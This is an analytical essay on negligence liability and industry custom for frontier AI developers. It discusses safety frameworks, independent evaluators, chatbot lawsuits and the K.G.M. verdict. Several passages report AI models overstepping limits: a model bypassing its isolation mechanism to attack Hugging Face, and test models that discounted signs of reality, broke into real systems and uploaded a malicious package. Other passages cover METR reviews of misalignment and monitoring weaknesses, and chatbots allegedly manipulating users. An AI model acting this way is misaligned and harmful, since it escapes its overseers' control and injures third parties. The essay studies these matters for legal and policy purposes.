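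Suppose that criminals use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured because her doctors cannot see her records. She did not choose the developer and could not have paid it to be more careful. Even if the hospital is one of the developer's customers, she took no part in their bargain. Her jury should treat custom only as evidence of which precautions were feasible and what they cost. She may have more difficulty getting to a jury at all. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on whether a developer is responsible for what criminals do with its model, as they differ on whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

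One safeguard may protect all three of these people, because a developer cannot easily test a model more thoroughly for the patient than for the subscriber. If people like the patient can win their cases, the level of care that juries demand for them will often protect customers too.

### Dean Ball's criticism

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in Hyperdimensional, says lawyers have struggled to develop negligence claims against software developers because it is hard to say what the standard of care is. Software companies offer their products as is and disclaim liability in long contracts. Ball doubts this protection will last for AI and thinks merely defending it is the riskiest course for the industry. But Ball objects to the "casino dynamics" of tort litigation, in which a few lucky plaintiffs win very large settlements.

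Ball considers several alternatives. Developers could accept a central regulator in return for limits on their liability. Companies or a standards body could write best practices, and a developer that followed them would be protected from lawsuits. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on its insurance. More ambitiously, AI systems could negotiate a contract for each commercial use, dividing the risk between developer and customer and providing compensation for bystanders. Developers that joined this system would be protected from tort claims.

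Ball is right that a developer cannot know in advance which precaution a jury will fault it for omitting. But jurors only have to judge that one precaution, which is often much easier than defining good software development.

The proposed safe harbor would also give custom more authority than it has now. If the companies wrote the best practices, the patient would have to accept a standard she had no part in making. A reader who commented on Ball's essay made this point about contracts, arguing that bystanders have no contract with the developer and that a rule leaving them to bear the harm from its carelessness is a policy choice too. The reader added that the developer can improve the model's safety much more easily than bystanders can.

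Ball concedes that contracts would probably not cover catastrophic risks, and thinks that liability alone does little to make companies guard against them because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. For these risks, Ball suggests narrow technical standards or collective insurance like the nuclear industry's.

### Liability and the search for danger

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability but finds a flaw that courts cannot fix. Test results can become evidence against the developer that ran the tests, so liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and from disclosing those they find. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do.

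A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. A model has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that would cost $50 million to fix and cause $100 million in expected harm if left alone. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw. The test is worthwhile for society because it offers a 10 percent chance of a $50 million gain. A developer that tests and fixes any flaw it finds expects to spend $6 million. If it does not test, and only one plaintiff in five can prove what the test would have found, it expects to pay $2 million in liability. Not testing saves the developer money if plaintiffs would win less than 60 percent of the time.

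If few developers ran a test, deferring to custom would let a company that skipped it argue in its defense that most of the others didn't know what it would have shown either. Under the T.J. Hooper rule, a jury could still find that every developer should have run it.

Hemel values litigation for the opposite reason, that it gives both sides an incentive to find out which precautions work. The two views are compatible because Hemel describes what happens after an accident and Ramakrishnan describes what happens before one. But most cases settle, and outsiders usually learn little from a settlement. Where the harm could be catastrophic, information that emerges only after the accident also comes too late.

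Ramakrishnan concludes that the United States urgently needs regulation that applies before anyone gets hurt. Government bodies or credibly neutral outside experts would have the power to make developers investigate and reduce their models' risks. If every frontier developer had to run a test, no developer would put itself at a legal disadvantage by running it or gain by remaining ignorant.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would also choose regulation over tort liability if they had to pick one, partly because a lawsuit cannot make a company pay more than it has. They would rather keep both, since regulators may be slow, know less than the companies, or come under the industry's influence. Unless a legislature says otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A developer that passed every required test could still have to explain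 to a jury why it omitted one the regulator had not thought of.

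## What counts as industry custom in frontier AI

Before a jury can weigh an industry's custom, one side has to prove that the custom exists. In *The T.J. Hooper*, there were many coastwise tugs, and a captain who knew the trade could estimate how many carried radios. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier of AI. Ramakrishnan gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as examples. In a group of five, one company's change of policy can turn a majority practice into a minority one.

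No rule sets how many companies must follow a practice before it counts as custom. In *Trimarco*, the New York court required only that the practice be fairly well defined in the same line of business. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind take a certain precaution, that is three of Ramakrishnan's five companies, but only three of the 20 that have signed an international pledge on frontier AI safety. A plaintiff suing a developer that skipped the precaution would argue that the five make up the line of business, and the developer would argue that all 20 do. The plaintiff has the better argument if the developer's models are about as capable as the leaders', because reasonable care depends on the circumstances and a weaker model does not pose the same danger.

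### How the developers compare

The latest independent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, ranging from whistleblowing policies to tests for dangerous abilities. The institute collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded each company in six areas and chose their own weights. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

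| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
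| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

The five American developers differ in their level of practice. Meta is well behind the top three, and xAI scored lower than two Chinese companies. A custom that covered all five would have to be quite modest.

The reviewers graded the companies against absolute standards, not against one another, so a C+ does not show whether Anthropic's practices were usual. The evidence behind the grades, which the institute published in long appendices, would be more useful in court than the grades. A developer's lawyer would object that the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so nobody could ask a reviewer to defend a particular score. The lawyer would also object that a few indicators partly measure agreement with the institute, such as whether the company answered its survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence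 that the institute had organized.

### Promises and practices

Custom is what companies do, but much of the public record consists of what they have said they will do.

The broadest promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. The signers agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for severe risks and what they will do when they find them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds.

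METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks the frameworks. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks, apparently as of late 2025. At about the same time, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signers that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on devices. So eight of the twenty signers had not fully kept their easiest promise, which was to publish a framework.

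All five of Ramakrishnan's frontier developers have published a framework, so publication is a real practice among them, but outsiders can rarely check whether they follow it. The index's reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. They found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release. Publication will also become weaker evidence of what companies choose to do, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make some of these practices mandatory for large developers.

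The most firmly established practice is testing models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do this fairly thoroughly. Meta does less, and the reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including a lack of data on whether its models can automate AI research. Federal officials may also start testing models regularly. According to PPC Land (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set a 30-day window for government review of powerful models before release, down from 90 days in a draft.

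Testing a model before a company's own staff use it is less common. The institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before employees use a model widely. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to internal use, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment. This matters in the worm case, where the model never left the laboratory. The developer could prove that it followed the industry's best-established custom, testing before public release, but that custom would have little to do with the accident.

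The leading developers also publish a report on each major model, usually called a system card or model card, that describes its tests and their results, though not always at release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, and xAI released Grok 4 that July without one. Anthropic also publishes periodic reports on the combined risk from all its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, says the August report runs to 186 pages and notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anyone noticed. A plaintiff could quote that admission against Anthropic,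 but would have no similar admission to use against a developer that published no such report.

Documents from standards bodies are weaker evidence of custom. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework is voluntary, and a developer's claim to follow it may mean very little. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to verify, but it covers management processes and provides little evidence of particular precautions. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained this certification.

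The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not a member. Hurwitz and Lu quote the Forum's top priority, to "Identify best practices and support standards development for frontier AI safety and security". A Forum paper recommending a precaution is good evidence that the members knew about the danger and thought the precaution workable, but it does not prove that all six adopted it.

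The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signers endorsed internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor to check them and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The companies had already adopted several of these practices, as reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

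The accord would help a plaintiff more than it would help the signers. It gives nobody a right to sue, but all five of Ramakrishnan's developers have now endorsed the same list of best practices, so a developer without an outside auditor would have trouble arguing that having one is impractical. A developer that adopted all four practices could still be negligent if they worked badly. As Deutscher points out, OpenAI had a mechanism for isolating the model that attacked Hugging Face, but the model bypassed it.

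### How custom falls

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, would acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The provision makes one company's standard depend on another's conduct. If every developer adopted it, a single careless release could lower safeguards across the industry, although the condition about staying more protective would limit the drop. The promised public acknowledgment would work against OpenAI in court, because a plaintiff could show the jury a dated statement that the company had known of a stronger safeguard, used it, and chosen to relax it.

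Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its unilateral commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Earlier versions had included that commitment, but let Anthropic relax its requirements in some circumstances if a rival pressed ahead recklessly or without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) recounts a public exchange about the decision between Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic's costly safety measures over the past year, such as strong biological safeguards, far outweighed the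 items on Calvin's list.

Amodei's broader defense is that Anthropic can raise the standard of industry custom by showing that a leading company can build AI responsibly, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". The strategy has had some success, since Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023 and eleven other companies had followed by late 2025. But companies can also follow one another in lowering their standards. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some had made their pledges depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

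A court hearing a negligence suit would need more evidence before treating the abandoned pledges as a former industry custom. A pledge to pause becomes a practice only when a company pauses, and a developer could truthfully say that its pledge had never required it to. A plaintiff could still use the old versions of the pledge to show that the developer once thought such a commitment workable. The developer would answer that it was workable only as long as rivals seemed likely to do the same. Jurors could accept that argument, which concerns the burden of the precaution.

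An expert describing a developer's practice would also have to know which version of its policy applied. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. An expert who relied on the wrong one could misstate the commitment at issue.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluation is one area where industry practice became stronger in late 2026. In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic and urged other frontier developers to do the same. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six METR staff, whom it compared to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with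 METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Only two of the five developers have embedded assessors, and they have had them for a matter of weeks, so the practice is not an industry custom. If an accident happened today at Google DeepMind, a plaintiff could use the two developers' arrangements to show that embedded assessors are feasible for a company of that size, and Google DeepMind could fairly reply that nobody yet knows whether they prevent accidents. All five developers have endorsed outside auditors in the White House accord, so that reply will be weaker if some of them still have none in a year or two.

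*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to assess it properly, and that METR has no authority Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works out of a research center that also hosts laboratory staff. The comparison with bank examiners is generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. But Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced its terms, and even evaluators without formal power can create a record, which may matter more in a lawsuit than formal power would.

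METR's first review of the August risk report shows what such a record contains. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older and narrower terms than the embedded team's. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions.

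Anthropic had argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

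If an accident happened in July 2026, the review would help Anthropic's defense, because outside experts agreed that a catastrophe was improbable. The review would help less with each more capable model, because their main reason for agreeing would gradually disappear. A plaintiff injured in 2027 could also use the review to prove that Anthropic had written notice of weaknesses in its monitoring by October 2026.

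In its later work, METR had wider access but less freedom to explain its conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) concerned the danger that AI might speed up AI research too fast for anyone to control. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was concerned that the confidential details could help its rivals move faster.

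That may be a good reason, but it limits how much the reviews can help establish or prove a custom. Rivals cannot copy a practice they cannot see, and an expert witness cannot describe it from the published text.

### Proving a custom in court

A lawyer usually proves custom through an expert who knows the trade. Few people know the practices of several frontier developers, and most of those who do have worked for one of them and owe it confidentiality. METR's staff might be the best witnesses. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside the companies could escape control, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The opposing lawyer would ask METR's staff about their social ties to the companies and what they had agreed to keep secret.

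Published documents can supply some of the evidence of custom. A plaintiff can usually put the defendant's own system cards and policies before the jury as the defendant's own statements. A rival's system card is harder to use, because it is normally hearsay when offered to prove that what it describes is true. The plaintiff would need an expert who had relied on it, or a witness from the rival.

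The most valuable evidence is private, but a plaintiff can demand the defendant's test logs, internal messages and drafts in discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant material. Staff warnings would be especially damaging. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A plaintiff who obtained those warnings would hardly need evidence of custom to prove that the danger was foreseeable.

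Rivals are not parties to the suit, so either side would have to subpoena them. A rival could object that its safety practices are trade secrets, and the judge could refuse the request, narrow it, or let only the lawyers and their experts see the documents. A rival with weak safeguards would not want a court to hear about them, but it also would not want a jury to set a demanding standard that it would later have to meet.

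Under the rules of evidence, if the company in the worm case disconnected its test machines after the accident, the plaintiff generally could not use that change to prove negligence, because allowing it could discourage repairs. The plaintiff could use it to show that disconnecting the machines was feasible, if the company denied that. This restriction generally does not cover improvements that rivals made on their own.

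### A company's own policies

A safety framework is attractive evidence for a plaintiff because the defendant wrote it. If the company in the worm case had promised to test hacking abilities only on disconnected machines, the promise would show that the company foresaw the danger and thought the precaution feasible. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a fatal collision involving a patrol car, the California Supreme Court held that jurors could consider the police department's own driving rules as evidence of what due care required.

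A company's policy does not by itself set the standard of care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a store's garden area, and the trial judge told jurors that the store's manuals tended to show what care the store regarded as ordinary. Indiana's Supreme Court held that this was an error and ordered a new trial. A company may ask its employees to do more than the law requires, so jurors must compare its conduct with what a reasonable company would have done, not with its own policies.

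The rule matters a great deal for frontier developers because much of what their frameworks contain is voluntary. If breaking a promise were automatically negligent, a developer that promised nothing would be safer in court than one that promised a lot and fell slightly short. Lawyers would advise vague language, and the index's reviewers already complain that the thresholds are too vague. Anthropic's separate compliance framework may reflect this pressure, since California can now penalize a large developer for violating its own published framework. Amodei's explanation that the company needed flexibility is consistent with that.

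The rule protects a company less when its policy is public. Someone who relied on a published promise can argue that the company misled them, even if the promise went beyond reasonable care.

### The chatbot cases

Ramakrishnan counts *Garcia v. Character Technologies* among the first major batch of tort suits over general-purpose models. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. She alleged that the company's founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, that Google had declined to release it because it did not meet the company's safety standards, and that the founders had then left to release the technology themselves. If a jury had believed this, it would have been strong evidence of notice but weaker evidence of custom, because one company's refusal in 2021 or so is not an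 industry practice.

In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway denied most of the motions to dismiss and let the negligence claim go forward. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what a careful chatbot company would have done.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine rely more on the defendant's own practice in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI once instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm and later told them to continue such conversations. They also allege that it compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to launch before a Google event. They point out that ChatGPT could reliably refuse requests for copyrighted text, which suggests that it could also have stopped conversations about suicide.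 These arguments concern feasibility as much as custom, and they show how a plaintiff can use a company's past against it without proving anything about its rivals. OpenAI denies responsibility and has argued that Adam Raine got around its safeguards and broke its terms of use. The case appears to be pending.

*New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports three newer suits, filed in San Francisco in October, that make similar claims. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly drew him, unprompted, into conversations that presented death as freedom. His family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT's safeguards are insufficient and that OpenAI designed it to maximize engagement. The other two plaintiffs allege that months of manipulation by the chatbot made them psychotic. As reported, none of these claims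 depends on OpenAI having done less than its competitors.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. These suits are at an early stage. Proof that other chatbots were equally dangerous would not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety.

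OpenAI responded publicly that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". If it argues this in court, it will have to prove what the rest of the industry does, and the states will be able to demand the evidence. Even if it succeeded, it would have shown only that its protections were better than its rivals', and all of them could still be too weak for a 15-year-old.

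## Whether a jury could find the whole frontier industry negligent

A jury could find the whole frontier industry negligent only indirectly, because jurors decide whether the companies on trial took reasonable care. If those companies omitted a precaution that none of their rivals took either, a verdict against them implies that the whole industry fell short. The asbestos verdict in *Borel* came close to this, but the jury found only four of the six manufacturers negligent, so jurors may treat companies differently even when they share a custom.

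### What the plaintiff would need

The plaintiff has to name a specific precaution, such as unplugging a test machine, because jurors cannot weigh the burden of "being more careful". The best choice is a precaution that imposes little burden, is easy to explain and is meant to prevent the kind of accident that happened.

The plaintiff must then prove that the precaution was available. This is harder when nobody in the industry used it, because a rival's practice is usually the best proof that a precaution works. Even in *The T.J. Hooper*, one line supplied its tugs with radios. Without such an example, the evidence has to come from another source, such as another industry, published research, an internal proposal that managers rejected, or the defendant's own practice in a different setting. The eye doctors in *Helling* could hardly call the pressure test impractical for younger patients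 when their profession routinely gave it to older ones. A developer that disconnects the machines it uses to test for biological weapons skills would have similar trouble explaining why it cannot disconnect the ones it uses to test for hacking.

An expert usually has to explain all this to the jury, and the plaintiff may struggle to find one. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the frontier laboratories founded and largely staff many of the organizations that test models for dangerous abilities, and that these organizations depend on the laboratories for access. Many of these former employees probably still have a financial stake in the laboratories. Academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. An expert who would testify that one developer was careless might be less willing to testify that all of them were.

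The plaintiff also has to show that the precaution would probably have prevented this particular injury, which was the hospital's difficulty with the imperfect monitor.

Jurors then have to know that a common practice can be unreasonable. In California, the pattern instruction on custom, CACI No. 413, serves this purpose. Both sides have a reason to request it, since it also allows jurors to count custom in the defendant's favor. A verdict can be overturned because of an error in the instructions, as happened to the customer who slipped at Wal-Mart.

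In California, nine of the twelve jurors are enough for a negligence verdict. The trial judge can still set the verdict aside if no substantial evidence supports it, or reweigh the evidence and order a new trial. Appeals judges seldom overturn a jury's view of an industry's custom, so a company that loses on that question will probably focus its appeal on legal arguments, such as that it owed no duty or that a statute protects it.

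### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The closest recent verdict came on March 25, 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing or operating Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., said she started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later. She blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters for addicting her and worsening her anxiety, depression and distress about her appearance.

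The case is a useful comparison because it went to the jury on negligence. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims before trial, reasoning that social media platforms are not products and that the flexible principles of negligence were "better suited to providing legal regulation of this new technology." A suit against a frontier developer could easily proceed the same way.

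Jurors completed a separate form for each company. The first two questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube were whether the company was "negligent in the design or operation of YouTube" and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The other questions concerned warnings, including whether "a reasonable platform designer or operator" would have given one. The form for Meta began with the same two questions about Instagram. Jurors answered yes to all of them. The YouTube form had no question about what other platforms did, and verdict forms seldom would, because custom is only evidence that jurors may use in deciding whether a company was negligent.

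The jury split 10–2 on negligence and 9–3 on damages and how to divide them, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). One more dissenter on damages would have left the jury without a valid answer. The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70 percent of it and Google for 30 percent. They also found that both companies had acted with malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, divided the same way. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. The companies behind TikTok and Snapchat had settled with K.G.M. before the trial for undisclosed sums but remain defendants in other cases.

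Reports of the trial do not mention either company defending itself by citing industry custom. They describe a dispute mostly about causation, in which the companies blamed K.G.M.'s troubled childhood and noted that her therapists had not identified social media as the cause of her problems. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) quotes parts of the jury instructions that told jurors not to hold the companies liable for allowing or recommending content that other people had posted, but none about custom.

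*Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that YouTube described itself as a video platform like television, not social media. This was the one argument YouTube made that would have mattered in a dispute over custom, because the parties would have had to settle which industry to compare it with. Both companies also described their safety features, some of which Google's lawyer said were more than a decade old. Jurors could weigh this evidence of the companies' own care without knowing what anyone else did.

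A custom defense would have carried risks. TikTok and Snap, two obvious companies for comparison, had just paid to avoid this trial, and the one comparison with competitors that press reports mention hurt Meta. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes an internal memo showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although users had to be at least 13. The closest thing to a custom defense came from outside the courtroom, when the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, whom Calvert quotes, wrote that all media try to keep their audiences, as television series and novels do with cliffhangers. Under the T.J. Hooper rule, jurors could have considered that point and still found the companies careless.

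K.G.M. therefore shows that jurors will sometimes condemn design features that several large companies use. It is much weaker evidence of how jurors would respond to a developer that proved an industry custom and relied on it.

On June 9, Judge Kuhl refused to order a new trial and rejected the companies' argument that they were shielded by Section 230, the federal law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what users post, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. She also refused to set the verdict aside, finding ample evidence for both the verdict and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and YouTube followed on July 13, and lawyers were to set out their arguments later, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users'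 social media addiction* (2026).

Calvert expects Section 230 to be a key issue. If the companies win on that ground, AI developers may not benefit much. Batt (2026), in *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*, argues that AI developers have a weaker claim to the statute's protection because a chatbot generates its own text instead of displaying what users post. Batt works for an organization that represents plaintiffs in chatbot suits, but the distinction is sensible. A ruling that the companies' design choices are protected speech could help AI developers more.

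### How a verdict affects other companies

A verdict binds only the parties to the case, so TikTok and Snap can contest every point in the next trial. Even Meta can contest a great deal, because each new plaintiff has to prove her own injury and its cause, and in California a judgment generally does not settle issues for other lawsuits while an appeal is pending.

But K.G.M.'s trial was a bellwether, a test case that helps the two sides in a large group of lawsuits estimate what the rest are worth. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP counts more than 10,000 individual claims against social media companies and more than 800 by school districts. If 10,000 plaintiffs each won what K.G.M. did, the total would be $60 billion. Many will lose or settle for far less, but a defendant that had expected to win every case now has to estimate what losing some will cost.

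Trials also make evidence public. One of K.G.M.'s lawyers said during deliberations that the case was historic whatever the outcome, partly because it had put the companies' internal documents on the public record. Lawyers in other cases can read those documents and look for similar ones at the companies they are suing.

Companies that nobody has sued may change their practices too. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised gaming, streaming, shopping and messaging services to audit their designs for features that plaintiffs might call addictive, and to record their reasons for keeping them. If enough of them follow the advice, a new custom will develop, and later plaintiffs will be able to use it as evidence against companies that ignore it.

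Unlike a jury verdict, a published opinion from a California appeals court binds trial courts throughout the state, so Meta and Google's appeals may produce a rule that applies to all their competitors. The rule could favor either side.

A verdict against one frontier developer would probably affect the others quickly, because there are few of them and they already watch one another closely. None of them could then easily claim not to have known of the danger. A verdict for the developer might encourage the others to keep a weak practice, although legally it would show only that one plaintiff had failed to persuade one jury.

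### When a shared custom makes companies liable together

Defendants usually cite industry custom in their defense, but in *Hall v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1972), a shared custom was a reason to hold companies liable together. Blasting caps, small detonators for larger explosives, had injured children in eighteen accidents. The children sued manufacturers and their trade association, complaining that the industry put no warnings on individual caps. In many of the accidents, nobody could tell which company had made the cap.

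Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in New York, refused to dismiss the claims. He held that companies that jointly controlled a risk could be jointly liable for it. The children could prove joint control by showing that the companies had agreed on their safety practices or had independently followed an industry-wide standard or custom. If the children also proved that one of the defendants had made the cap, each company would have to show that it had not. Weinstein did not decide whether the companies had been careless.

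Weinstein thought that a rule suitable for an industry of five or ten producers might be unreasonable for one with countless small producers. In 1980, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, the California Supreme Court declined to apply his theory to the drug DES, which about 200 companies had made, partly because federal regulators had largely determined how the industry tested and labeled it. The court instead created a rule under which each company could be liable in proportion to its market share. Few courts have held companies liable on the theory in *Hall*.

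Frontier AI would fit industry-wide liability better than DES did, because it has only a handful of leading developers, and most of them belong to the same industry group. But plaintiffs will seldom need the theory, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers usually has records of what the model did. The theory could matter if criminals attacked a hospital with code that an AI model had clearly written, but nobody could tell which model. The hospital would still have to prove that the developers' common practice was careless. Developers that write safety standards together might produce better standards than any of them would alone, but those standards would also be evidence of joint control.

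### An easier case: security tests that reached real systems

Several developers' models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face in July. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its Claude models. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

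That makes four of the five companies on Ramakrishnan's list of frontier developers. If the victims sued, each developer could say that its rivals had made the same mistake.

Under the Hand formula, a jury could find the whole industry negligent for omitting a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose that fully isolating a developer's security tests would cost $3 million a year, and that without isolation there is a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that does $400 million in harm. The expected harm is then $8 million a year. If isolation would prevent all of it, the developer is negligent for omitting it, even if every other developer omits it too. But if isolation would remove only a quarter of the risk, because models could still get out through an employee's laptop or a flaw in the isolation software, it would prevent only $2 million of expected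 harm, and omitting it would not be negligent. In this example, omitting isolation is negligent only if isolation would remove more than 37.5 percent of the risk.

That threshold depends heavily on the probability of an accident.

| Yearly chance of a $400 million accident | Expected harm | Share of the risk that isolation must remove to be worth $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2 million | Not worth it even if it removes all the risk |
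| 1% | $4 million | 75% |
| 2% | $8 million | 37.5% |
| 5% | $20 million | 15% |

A careful developer might have put the chance at 0.5 percent in early 2026, when such accidents were rare or unknown, but not in October, after four companies' models had broken into real systems within a few months. A court would judge each developer by what it should have known at the time of its own accident, so the first developer to have one might escape liability for an omission that would be negligent a few months later.

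Besides adding equipment costs, isolating a model from the internet may make it harder to test realistically, and a poor test could miss a dangerous ability. This is part of the burden of the precaution, but a jury might doubt how much it matters. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so at least one frontier developer thought it could manage without that access for a time.

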